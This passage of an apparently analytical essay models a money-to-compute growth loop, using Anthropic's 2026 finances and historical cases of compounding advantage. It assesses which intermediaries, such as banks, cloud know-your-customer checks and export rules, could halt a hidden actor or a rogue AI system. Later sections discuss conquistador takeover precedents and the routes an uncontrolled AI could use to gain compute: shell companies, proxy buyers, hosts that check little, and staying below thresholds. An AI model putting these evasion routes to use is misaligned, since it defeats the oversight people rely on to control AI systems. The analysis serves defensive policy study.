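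The unspent money still speeds up the loop, because suppliers and lenders accept promises of payment from a company with large reserves and can sue it if it doesn't pay. In a deal called Big Sky, a company created for the purpose raised $35 billion, mostly by borrowing, to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt, and the chips have some resale value if the deal fails.

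Credit can make the loop grow much faster, but it also magnifies losses, as an invented example shows. A company with a loop gain of 1.17 per quarter and no credit doubles its compute in about 13 months. If lenders add three dollars to each dollar of its own, at 3 per cent interest a quarter, the company earns 68 cents on the four dollars and pays 9 cents in interest. Its own money then grows by 59 per cent a quarter and doubles in about four and a half months. But if loop gain falls to 0.9, the company loses 49 per cent of its own money in a quarter.

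Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders, so they profit from its growth. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more. They also sell Anthropic compute and resell its models. Part of what Google invests returns to Google as payment for compute, which makes it harder to separate the loop's earnings from outside money. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Google was also among the buyers in November, when Anthropic's share sale and related private placements raised more than $107 billion. That is over three times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year.

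### What slowed the loop

In spring 2026 Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. According to The Decoder, its service for software developers was available 98.95 per cent of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, which means it was down for about 23 hours. Established cloud companies typically manage 99.99 per cent, which would be about 13 minutes of outages over the same period. The founder of the software company Retool preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI because of the outages. Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy times. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute for programming and business products.

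More money could not have quickly fixed the shortage. The head of the cloud company Vultr said customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. An analyst quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) also blamed shortages of memory and limited chip manufacturing. When demand again exceeded Anthropic's capacity in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of compute on short contracts, which cost much more than its long ones. Anthropic said this was a main reason it returned to an operating loss.

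By autumn demand was also growing more slowly. One analyst calculated that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88 per cent in February to 4 per cent in September, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Customers had started to limit their engineers' spending, and large ones such as Meta and Microsoft were pushing staff towards in-house tools. Daily use of OpenAI's rival programming tool, Codex, had risen tenfold since early August. Anthropic's September model, Opus 5.5, also cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent, so customers must buy two-thirds more tasks to spend as much as before. Some of the slowdown may have been seasonal, but it looks a lot like saturation in the market where Anthropic had its advantage.

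Safety problems caused shorter delays. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October. OpenAI released a newer model in November, but a shelved model uses up compute without earning anything. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

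### How much of the progress comes from the loop

Revenue cannot have paid for most of the models that earned it. Anthropic's income in 2025 didn't cover its non-compute costs, so investors in effect paid for the training behind the growth in early 2026. Revenue became large enough to pay for training only during 2026, and much of the compute ordered with that revenue will arrive in 2027 or later.

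Compute is also only one source of progress. Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that algorithms improve three- to tenfold a year across the industry. If the two gains multiply, and the extra spending bought proportionally more compute, compute accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the combined improvement, measured in doublings. The two contributions can't be fully separated, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They also learn from other companies' discoveries, which Anthropic's revenue did not pay for.

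Anthropic's revenue had grown fast by the summer of 2026, yet thezvi describes the third quarter as a rough patch for its models compared with the competition. He credits Opus 5.5 with restoring its lead, though that was before OpenAI's November release. The rough patch is only weak evidence against the loop, because there is a long delay between earning money and using the chips it buys. Still, the main developers have so far improved at similar rates despite very different revenue growth.

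Anthropic can also turn capability into more capability faster, without depending on sales, by using Claude in its research. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A share of code is a poor measure of research speed, and any capability Anthropic gains this way is weak evidence about the loop through money.

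### What a hidden actor would lack

A hidden actor with Anthropic's 2025 accounts would have failed, because it would have had no investors to cover its losses. Such an actor has to earn a surplus from the first cycle or start with enough money to last until it does. It also has to pay for compute with money it already has, so a thief with $6 million can order only $6 million of compute, while Anthropic's commitments are almost seven times its cash. With the invented loop gain of 1.17, that is the difference between doubling in 13 months and doubling in four and a half months.

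The actor would also have trouble getting the cheapest compute. No supplier is likely to build a data centre for a customer it can't identify or sue, and the actor could hardly go to court if the chips never arrived. It would be left with short-term compute, which costs more and helped push Anthropic into a loss.

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year. A capable AI system could use copies of itself for much of the programming and research, saving on wages. But it would still need people or companies to sign leases and reassure lenders, and customers willing to give an unknown supplier access to their software. Anthropic reaches businesses that already have accounts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft by selling through those companies, and these sales brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026.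 A hidden actor would have to find such customers itself or pay someone with a legal identity to find them.

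## How fast single advantages have compounded in the past

Anthropic's revenue run rate doubled every two to five months until the summer of 2026. Older cases of fast growth have mostly ended, so they also show what stops it.

| Case | Advantage | Growth | Time per turn | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medallion fund, 1988–2018 | Predicting price moves | Doubling in 1.4 years before fees | Probably days | The strategies could not absorb more money |
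| Korean bitcoin gap, 2017–18 | Access to both markets | Up to 43% per turn | Days to weeks | Limits on taking money out of Korea |
| Bitcoin mining, 2009–17 | Better machines, sooner | All miners' computing power doubled every 76 days | A week to many months | A fixed reward, rivals and late deliveries |
| Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | Weapons, horses and practice at conquest | Army doubled roughly every five months | Months | The empire had fallen, and the Spanish crown took charge |

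### A trading fund that stopped growing

The investment company Renaissance Technologies has run the Medallion fund since 1988. According to CXO Advisory, the finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 invested at the start would have grown to $398.7 million before fees by the end of 2018. That is a compound return of 63.3 per cent a year, which doubles the money every 1.4 years. The better-known figure of 66 per cent is the simple average of the yearly returns, which is higher than the compound rate whenever returns vary.

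Investors received less, because the fees eventually rose to 5 per cent of assets and 44 per cent of profits, according to a CFA Institute book review. Voronoi's *Jim Simons' Medallion Fund vs. S&P 500 Returns* reports that the same $100 would have become $2.1 million after fees. That is about 38 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years. All these figures come from a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, because the fund is secretive. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* adds that, before fees, the fund had no losing year in 31 years.

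But no investor actually turned $100 into $398.7 million. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* reports that Medallion is now open only to the company's employees and appears to pay out large sums every year to stay the same size. At 63.3 per cent a year, a $10 billion fund that kept its profits would grow to more than $1.3 trillion in ten years, but its own orders would wipe out the price errors it trades on long before then.

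Renaissance's larger funds, which are open to outsiders, support this explanation because the company could not repeat its best results with more money. Medallion gained 25 per cent after fees in 2016, a slow year for the fund, while two of the larger funds gained 21.5 and 10.7 per cent and charged lower fees, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* reports that Cornell called the outside funds' returns "relatively mundane".

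The average return of Renaissance's Medallion fund was about twice its volatility, a ratio that in theory lets money double in about four months. Medallion's money took four times as long to double, even though Renaissance kept the fund small. Renaissance had the cash and the motive to buy faster computers or hire more researchers if either could have let the fund invest more money profitably.

### A profit that could not leave the country

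In the winter of 2017–18, bitcoin cost much more in South Korea than in the United States. A trader could buy bitcoin for dollars, send it to a Korean exchange, sell it for won, change the won back into dollars and start again. Buying in one market to sell at a higher price in another is called arbitrage, and it usually closes such price gaps quickly.

The economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar studied 34 cryptocurrency exchanges in 19 countries and found price differences between them that often lasted for hours and sometimes for weeks, according to their summary in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Trading and Arbitrage in Cryptocurrency Markets* (2019). An early abstract of their study, reproduced in Quantpedia's *Arbitrage Opportunities in Cryptocurrency Markets*, puts total arbitrage profits from December 2017 to February 2018 at more than $1 billion.

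Makarov and Schoar (2020), in *Trading and arbitrage in cryptocurrency markets*, point to capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money across borders, as a cause of the price gaps. The gaps were much larger between countries than within them, and smaller when traders exchanged one cryptocurrency for another. We would expect this pattern if controls were the cause, because traders can move cryptocurrency across borders freely but not Korean won. Controls may not be the whole explanation, since prices in Japan also differed a lot from those in the United States, even though Japan's controls are much looser than Korea's. Slow bank transfers and distrust of some exchanges probably contributed.

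BloombergQuint's *Bitcoin's 43% Arbitrage Trade Is a Lot Tougher Than It Looks* describes the gap between bitcoin prices in Korea and elsewhere near its height. A trader who could have reinvested everything at 43 per cent would have multiplied the money about 36 times in ten turns. But Quartz's *An insider’s account of Korea’s clandestine bitcoin trade* explains that anyone who wanted to send $50,000 worth of won abroad within a year needed documents and official approval. If a trader could take out exactly $50,000 a year, $35,000 of bitcoin would fill the allowance at a 43 per cent gap, and the profit would be $15,000 a year however rich or skilful the trader was.

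A cap like this limits growth far more than a constant percentage loss, which still allows exponential growth. Under a cap, the trader earns the same sum every year, so loop gain falls towards one as the trader's wealth grows.

Some people got around the limit. A trader told Quartz he had made over $300,000 in less than eight weeks, though Quartz could not verify this and thought his method probably skirted the rules. Even at a 43 per cent price gap, he would have had to take about $1 million out of Korea, twenty times the threshold for approval. He also had to avoid questions about money laundering and risk the price falling while his bitcoin was in transit.

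The controls limited the profit but also made it possible, because without them other traders would have closed the gap. The gap still shrank when the cryptocurrency boom ended, and after a revival in early 2021 it settled at about 2 per cent, according to The Tie's *Cross-Border Arbitrage Opportunity Analysis*. At that level, a trader using the full $50,000 allowance would earn about $1,000 a year.

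### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the closest historical case to a loop from money to compute, because miners spend their income on machines that earn them more. The machines compete to find a number that passes a mathematical test, which they can do only by guessing. About every ten minutes one succeeds, and its owner receives new bitcoins. The network adjusts the difficulty of the test roughly every two weeks to keep this pace constant.

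More computing power therefore changes who gets the bitcoins but not how many there are:

income = R × q / (q + Q)

where R is the total reward, q is one miner's computing power and Q is everyone else's. The reward was 1,800 bitcoins a day in July 2017, according to Taylor (2017), a computer scientist's history of mining hardware. Suppose all the other miners together own 99 identical machines and don't react when one miner expands.

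| Miner's machines | Share of all machines | Bitcoins per day | Bitcoins per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | 9% | 165 | 16.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 905 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1,638 | 1.6 |

If a Bitcoin miner with 1 per cent of the network's computing power ran a thousand times as many machines while other miners added none, its income would rise only 91-fold. In practice, the others also added computing power. From 2009 to 2017, mining difficulty rose by an average of 13.7 per cent every two weeks, doubling every 76 days. A miner had to double its computing power at the same rate just to keep its share of the reward, which itself halves about every four years.

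Each machine also earned less as it aged. At that average growth rate, Taylor calculates, a machine's lifetime income is about 8.4 times what it earns in its first two weeks, and 57 per cent of that income comes in the first three months. In July 2017 a leading machine cost $2,100 and supplied about 1/440,000 of the network's computing power. It earned about $10 a day with bitcoin at $2,500. If difficulty had kept rising at the average rate, it would have earned about $1,200 over its life, before electricity costs. The buyer could make a profit only if difficulty rose more slowly or bitcoin's price rose.

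Bitcoin's price rose from $0.08 in July 2010 to $2,500 seven years later, which explains much of what miners earned in dollars. But people who only held bitcoin gained from the rise too. *Correct Cryptocurrency ASIC Pricing*, a study of what mining machines are worth, constructed investment portfolios that imitate a machine's income, and these portfolios did significantly better than the machines.

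### The miners who got there first

A few early bitcoin miners had a loop gain far above one. Miners first used ordinary processors, then GPUs. In January 2013 the first customer received a machine built around chips designed only for mining. It had cost 108 bitcoins and earned about 15 on its first day, according to *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, 2018). At that rate it would have paid for itself in about a week.

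That rate could not last, because the machine's maker, Avalon, had sold 300 of them in its first batch. Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin grows up, gets its own hardware* estimated that about 300 would match the computing power of the whole existing network, so once all of them were running, each would earn roughly half as much as the first one did. According to one claim repeated in the post, Avalon sold machines that could repay their price in days because it could raise the money for manufacturing only by selling them in advance.

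A rival, ASICMiner, kept its bitcoin-mining machines and shared the income with its investors. It raised about $160,000 in August 2012, and by October 2013 its share price, measured in bitcoin, had risen fortyfold, doubling about every two and a half months. Part of that rise reflected hopes for future income. ASICMiner then had trouble expanding its data centre and started selling machines as well.

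A long cycle time can greatly reduce what a machine earns. Customers of another company, Butterfly Labs, paid for machines from June 2012, expecting delivery that November, but the company needed almost another year to clear the backlog. At the average growth in difficulty, a machine that arrives a year late earns less than 4 per cent of what it would have earned if delivered on time. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC, concluded that the late machines could never earn what the company had promised.

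In the long run, miners lost most of their gains to competition. Prat and Walter (2018), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, show that new miners enter whenever a machine's expected income exceeds its cost, and that their entry pushes income back down. Their model has only two fitted parameters, yet it closely tracks the growth of the network's computing power over several years. In the published version, Prat and Walter (2021) conclude that miners spent a significant share of their rewards on equipment and made limited profits. By 2017 the best mining chips were about 8,000 times as energy-efficient as GPUs, but they gave no miner a lasting advantage because every surviving miner had to buy them.

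### Small groups that took over empires

Power, like money, can compound. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a small group can take control of a much larger society without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. His examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

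Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the success of Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and left. He attributes the rest to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had gained from earlier conquests. Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent a century capturing ports around Africa.

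Cortés's campaign worked like a loop, since success attracted allies and allies made further success easier. He landed in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. By Kokotajlo's count, local allies made up 98 per cent of his army, so the whole army was about fifty times the size of its Spanish contingent. If it grew that much in 28 months, it doubled about every five months. It could grow so fast because Cortés was winning over armies that other people had already raised, which takes less time than raising new ones.

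Those allies are also a reason to doubt that a tiny group conquered an empire. They had their own quarrel with the Aztecs, and to them the Spaniards were a useful addition to a large revolt. The surviving accounts may obscure this. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the conquerors' letters and memoirs present the war as just and the native population as childlike, so these accounts probably exaggerate how much Spanish cunning achieved.

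Another objection is that the conquests owed much to European diseases, above all smallpox. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, and that even if it cut the Americans' strength by 90 per cent, the Spaniards were still vastly outnumbered. But an epidemic can weaken an army by more than the share of soldiers it kills, because it also kills commanders and breaks up the chain of command. The objection does not apply to Afonso, but he had more reinforcements and support from Portugal than the other two had from Spain. In all three cases, the small group had help from disease, a state or large local allies. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that reading several history books did not change his overall opinion.

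### The cases that people remember

Famous cases show how fast an advantage can compound at best, but they are weak evidence of how fast it usually does. Cornell studied the Medallion fund because its returns were extraordinary. Luck is a poor explanation for returns of 63 per cent a year over three decades, when the US stock market returned about 10 per cent a year. But thousands of other funds with clever staff never came close.

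The same caution applies to ASICMiner. Taylor counts more than 37 attempts to build mining chips, and at least two of the companies went out of business after a competitor delivered first. If an investor had put equal sums into 37 such projects, and one had returned forty times the money and the rest nothing, the overall gain would have been only 8 per cent. The actual average was higher because a few other chip makers also did well.

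Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the winners. His three conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, two of them took the two largest empires in the Americas, and he sees no long list of failed attempts. He also says that he predicted a third case from the first two and found Afonso by looking for one. But a search for successful conquerors will not turn up failed ones like Pánfilo de Narváez, who marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. Only four of them made it back to Spanish territory.

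However, the average may be the wrong measure of danger. If hundreds of actors try to run the loop, the danger depends mostly on how far the luckiest and most capable of them gets.

### Whether AI would be faster

An AI system could outpace these people if their progress was limited by how much they could attend to, whom they could trust and how quickly they could hire. Its advantage would be much smaller if the limits came from markets, laws and suppliers.

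In the cases involving money, the limits were mostly of the second kind. Medallion already traded by computer, and it ran out of profitable trades before it ran out of cash. Bitcoin mining machines ran day and night with little human attention, but a cleverer miner would still have competed for the same 1,800 bitcoins a day. A Korean bank would have asked an AI system's human partner for the same documents as anyone else.

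Better engineering could have shortened some of the delays. Butterfly Labs' chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, so the company had to redesign all its machines. An AI system that avoided such a mistake would have earned income in the valuable early months, although it would still have had to wait for the chip factory.

Human limits mattered most in the conquests. Cortés negotiated through interpreters with one group at a time, and his experience reached Pizarro slowly and second-hand. Copies of an AI system could negotiate with many groups at once and share what they learned within minutes. Each group would still have to decide that the alliance served its interests, as the Aztecs' enemies did when they joined Cortés. But an AI system that found such allies among data centre owners could use their chips without buying any.

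## Which intermediaries could break the loop

The traders who exploited the Korean bitcoin gap ran into a limit because they could legally send won abroad only through a bank. Most steps of the loop also depend on some company that could refuse to serve the actor. Such a company is a chokepoint only if it has few competitors the actor could turn to instead, is hard to replace once lost, and can act within one cycle, before the money has moved to the next step.

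The table applies these tests to six kinds of intermediary. Model hosts are companies that sell access to finished models, which they run on their own chips.

| Intermediary | Few providers? | Hard to replace? | Able to act within one cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | No, and many countries barely supervise them | No, for small sums | Yes, if an alert arrives before the thief withdraws |
| Stablecoin issuers | Yes | No, because a thief can swap into bitcoin or ether | Yes, sometimes within hours |
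| Banks | Few accept risky customers | Yes, a new account can take weeks | Usually, if the cycle lasts a month or more |
| Cloud providers | Few for large clusters, many for single servers | Only for large clusters | Yes, they can switch a customer off at once |
| Chip sellers | One dominant designer, but many resellers | Yes, for the newest chips | Only before delivery |
| Model hosts | Few for the strongest closed models | Partly, since open models are free but weaker | Yes, once they notice the misuse |

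No intermediary passes all three tests for every actor. Cloud providers come closest when the actor wants a frontier-scale cluster, but they fail when it wants only a few servers.

The number of providers matters because the actor needs only one to accept it as a customer. Suppose each provider turns away 90 per cent of suspicious customers, and the providers decide independently. An actor that tries three providers has a 27 per cent chance of finding one that will serve it, and the chance rises to 88 per cent if it tries 20.

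### What blocking does to growth

If intermediaries block 30 per cent of the value in each cycle, loop gain falls by 30 per cent, whichever step they control. The table compares this with adding 60 days to each cycle. It covers two actors, both starting with the 60-day cycle from the earlier worked example. One has that example's gain of 1.33, and the other has an invented gain of 4.

| | Loop gain 1.33 | Loop gain 4 |
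|---|---|---|
| No interference | Doubles in 145 days | Doubles in 30 days |
| 30% of value blocked | Gain falls to 0.93 and the loop shrinks | Doubles in 40 days |
| 60 days added to each cycle | Doubles in 289 days | Doubles in 60 days |

Blocking stops a loop only if the blocked share exceeds 1 − 1/G, where G is the gain per cycle. That threshold is 25 per cent for the weaker loop and 75 per cent for the stronger one, which has a gain of 4. Blocking a smaller share only slows growth, and a delay can slow a strong loop more. In six months, the actor with the stronger loop would multiply its compute 64-fold if left alone, about 22-fold with 30 per cent blocked, and eightfold if a delay doubled the length of each cycle. A delay alone never brings the gain below one, but it gives defenders time to repair flaws and rivals time to catch up, both of which reduce the actor's income.

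Blocking 30 per cent of the value is harder than refusing 30 per cent of the requests, because a customer whom a seller refuses still has its money, unlike one whose funds are frozen. If the customer then pays another seller 20 per cent more, it gets only a sixth less compute for the same money. A gain of 1.33 falls to 1.11, which is still above 1, so the loop keeps growing.

### When spammers lost their banks

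The best evidence on cutting off payment comes from the sale of unlicensed medicines and counterfeit software through spam. Customers mostly paid by card, so each seller needed an account with a bank in the Visa or Mastercard network. A group of computer scientists made 76 purchases from such sites, traced the payments and published the results in 2011. Three banks handled the money for the sites advertised in more than 95 per cent of the spam emails in the study.

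*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, explains why this made banks a better target than websites. A seller could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank could take weeks. Banks also held about 10 per cent of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, and a seller who lost the account could lose that money too.

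The owners of the copied brands had begun to use this weakness. They bought something from a suspicious site, found out which account received the payment and complained to the card network. The network then told the bank to act or face fines. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales organisations for two years, attempted 676 purchases from them and obtained records of about 170 complaints. Nearly all the accounts named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

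After an account had disappeared following a complaint, the researchers' next purchase went through a different bank in 69 per cent of cases and failed in 21 per cent. But sellers also lose accounts for other reasons, and without a complaint the next purchase failed almost as often, in 18 per cent of cases. The overall figures hide a difference between the two trades:

| Next purchase failed | No complaint | After a complaint |
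|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 26 of 141 (18%) | 4 of 32 (13%) |
| Software | 8 of 44 (18%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |

The numbers are small, but the sellers' messages to one another support them. One participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all the programmes selling counterfeit software had closed. A major software company had pursued each of them and every new account they opened, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to take them. The campaign against medicines was less complete, and the trade was larger and more profitable. This fits the arithmetic, since pressure that stops a weak loop may only slow a stronger one.

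Some sellers that lost their bank accounts opened new ones. PharmCash, a medium-sized seller of medicines, had accounts at a bank in Mauritius and another in Georgia. Both accounts disappeared after complaints in November 2011, and PharmCash opened new ones at the same two banks. A second round of complaints ended those as well, and it moved to two banks in China. Similarly, when one bank in Azerbaijan stopped serving such merchants, several of the largest sellers moved to another bank in the same country.

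Sellers also found ways to keep their accounts. Two software sellers stopped offering the complaining company's products, which left it no grounds for further complaints. Others disguised their business. In 2010 almost 90 per cent of the medicine purchases carried the correct industry code, but by 2012 some 70 per cent carried a false one, such as the code for grocery shops. One software seller took payments through a car rental agency in Spain. In a later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described payment companies that shared blacklists to block investigators' test purchases while letting real customers through.

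Regulators still use the method. In a statement on a case against a payment company, FTC commissioners Ferguson and Meador write that the agency has brought such cases for more than two decades.

The spam cases are a limited guide to the loop for two reasons. First, a 30-day response is fast enough against an actor with a 60-day cycle, but an actor with a weekly cycle and a gain of 1.33 would triple its compute in 30 days. Second, the campaign relied on two card networks that could punish any bank in the world that kept serving the sellers. Nobody has that kind of authority over cryptocurrency brokers. In the market for AI chips, Nvidia and the US government come closest to having it.

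### Proposals to check cloud customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to identify their largest AI customers, as banks must identify theirs. A cloud company would establish who owns and directs the customer, check this against official registers and ask what the compute is for. It would report customers that fit a high-risk profile, for example because the source of their money is unclear. Unlike a chip seller, it could also cut off the customer's access later.

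The duty would begin at a threshold of total computing operations, which a provider can work out from the chip-hours it bills. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which they estimated would cost about $50 million. They expected this to affect few customers, since most use either far less or far more.

In a footnote, they also consider an AI customer that spreads like a computer worm and seeks more compute to copy itself. They argue that checking that every customer is a genuine legal entity would help prevent this. But such a system could stay far below their threshold. By the earlier estimates, $10 million rents less than a quarter of the compute used for GPT-4, and the proposal leaves the running of finished models for later work. It would therefore obstruct an actor trying to train a frontier model much more than one trying to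 run copies.

Customers could also split a large project among several providers or hide their identity behind shell companies. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information with each other, though US competition law may restrict this. Splitting a project helps an actor that runs copies of a model more than one that needs connected chips for training.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have applied to smaller customers too. It would have required US cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, of the people who ultimately own them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, foreign resellers would have had to do the same, and the department could have banned or restricted customers or whole countries. Companies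 would have had a year to comply once the rule was final, Mondaq reported, and would have had to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025.

### The law in force since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued a different rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The US already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to close this gap, which Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces to a 2009 official opinion that providing computing capacity was not an export.

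A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) lists 22 such countries, including Russia and North Korea. Data centres that already provide that much compute have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

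"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The thief who kept $6 million in the opening example could rent about 460 H100s for three months, which is below the threshold.

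Above the threshold, the rule works partly as an identity check, because suppliers have to ask foreign data centres about their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre refuses to answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. The rule also covers customers who train or provide models for companies from the listed countries, so a direct customer's clean record is not enough. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the US.

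The rule's main limitation as a way to break the loop is that it applies by nationality. It could hinder a North Korean hacking group that wanted a large cluster, but it would not forbid a data centre from serving an AI system behind a shell company in, say, Portugal, as long as nobody from a listed country owned the company or used its models. The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill.

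### What Chinese buyers pay

Chinese AI companies are a natural experiment in what happens when many buyers lose their usual suppliers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reported that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, which costs about $600,000 elsewhere, had sold in China for $2.8 million. At that price, a buyer gets 21 cents' worth of compute for each dollar (b = 0.21). In the worked example with r at 5, loop gain would fall from 1.33 to about 0.43. The comparison is rough because a purchased rack keeps some resale value.

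US controls do not explain all such mark-ups. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 in China, about three times as much as a year earlier, although the US licenses some sales of that chip. The Chinese government was holding back approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

Chinese companies still got chips. They bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards during the year, and many companies rented chips abroad. Tencent arranged to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia from the US company Oracle. The AI developer Moonshot discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more in Europe, and one source said it might have to pay 30 to 50 per cent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. That premium is much smaller than the one on the smuggled rack, so how much a blocked route costs a buyer depends mostly on the next best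 route.

Nvidia has reportedly tried to narrow this route too, by telling cloud companies orally that at least 51 per cent of their services must go to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and existing leases can continue. Nvidia had earlier cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half, but this shifted demand instead of reducing it, as more Chinese companies turned to renting.

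These reports predate the November rule, so they cannot show how well it works. The buyers are also large companies with lawyers, bank accounts and known owners. A hidden actor would find it harder to lease thousands of chips, but it might need only a few dozen.

### Are small servers too common to police?

In online debates about AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, some people expect crime to be hard to prevent but payments for compute to be fairly easy to stop. They argue that more copies of a system can do more work but also leave more traces, which makes the whole group easier to find and shut down.

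Others reply that GPUs are scattered around the world and nobody tracks most of them. An AI system could pay people to buy gaming cards in shops, have hardware delivered to intermediaries or set up a sham start-up. It could place the machines in an ordinary office or with a hosting company that makes few checks on its customers. One participant reported having just rented three servers, each with eight H100s, without any identity check.

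The technical obstacles to this are modest for a medium-sized model. DeepSeek's R1 is far too large for one gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but 16 such cards could hold a compressed version. A hypothetical model with 10 trillion weights would need about 20 servers with eight H100s each. For every text fragment, each server would have to pass perhaps 32 kilobytes of data to the next. A connection of one gigabyte per second could carry about 30,000 fragments per second, enough for slow but useful work.

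Defenders could find such a network more easily if its parts were linked. The $6 million thief's 460 chips would fill about 58 servers. Suppose investigators have a 2 per cent chance of discovering any given server in a month. If the servers have nothing in common, the thief loses about one a month and can replace it. If a shared wallet or login leads investigators from one server to all the others, the thief has a 69 per cent chance of losing everything within the month.

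Even those who doubt that anyone could shut such systems down completely accept that governments could keep them away from most of the world's chips, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Small groups of copies would probably survive a determined search. But to grow to frontier scale, they would have to enter a market with few sellers, where each contract gets more scrutiny.

### What identity checks cost

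Extending checks to every small rental would close part of the gap but add compliance costs. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial companies spent $274 billion worldwide in 2022 on compliance with rules against financial crime, yet criminals still use shell companies. Enforcement matters as much as the rule itself. From 1972 until 1985, US banks largely ignored a duty to report large cash transactions. After one bank was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to split their transactions into sums below the limit.

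Checks on cloud customers would miss some fronts for criminals or AI systems and wrongly flag some honest customers. Suppose 20 of a provider's 100,000 customers are fronts, and a check catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 18 fronts and about 1,000 honest customers. Some criminals or AI systems would pass because a person with a valid passport had agreed to sign for them. A thief using somebody else's access key would never face the check.

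Identity checks may also drive away honest customers. When one of the spam-advertised pharmacies began to demand photo identification, a marketer who sent it customers complained that only about 10 per cent of his orders still went through. People buying medicines have special reasons for discretion, but so do companies that train models on medical records or trade secrets. Egan and Heim warn that strict US rules could push such customers towards providers in less regulated countries.

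They therefore suggest a light check for all cloud customers and a thorough one only above the threshold, based on information the provider already has. Some cloud services encrypt customers' work so even the provider cannot read it. The provider can still see who pays, how many chips they use and how the chips are connected, but it may not be able to tell a company testing its own software from a thief searching for flaws in somebody else's.

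## Finance and computing without gatekeepers

Identity checks work only where a company decides whom to serve. Someone who keeps tokens in their own wallet, swaps them through a smart contract and rents a stranger's GPU may never deal with such a company. But most permissionless services still depend on somebody who can freeze funds, refuse users or switch off the service.

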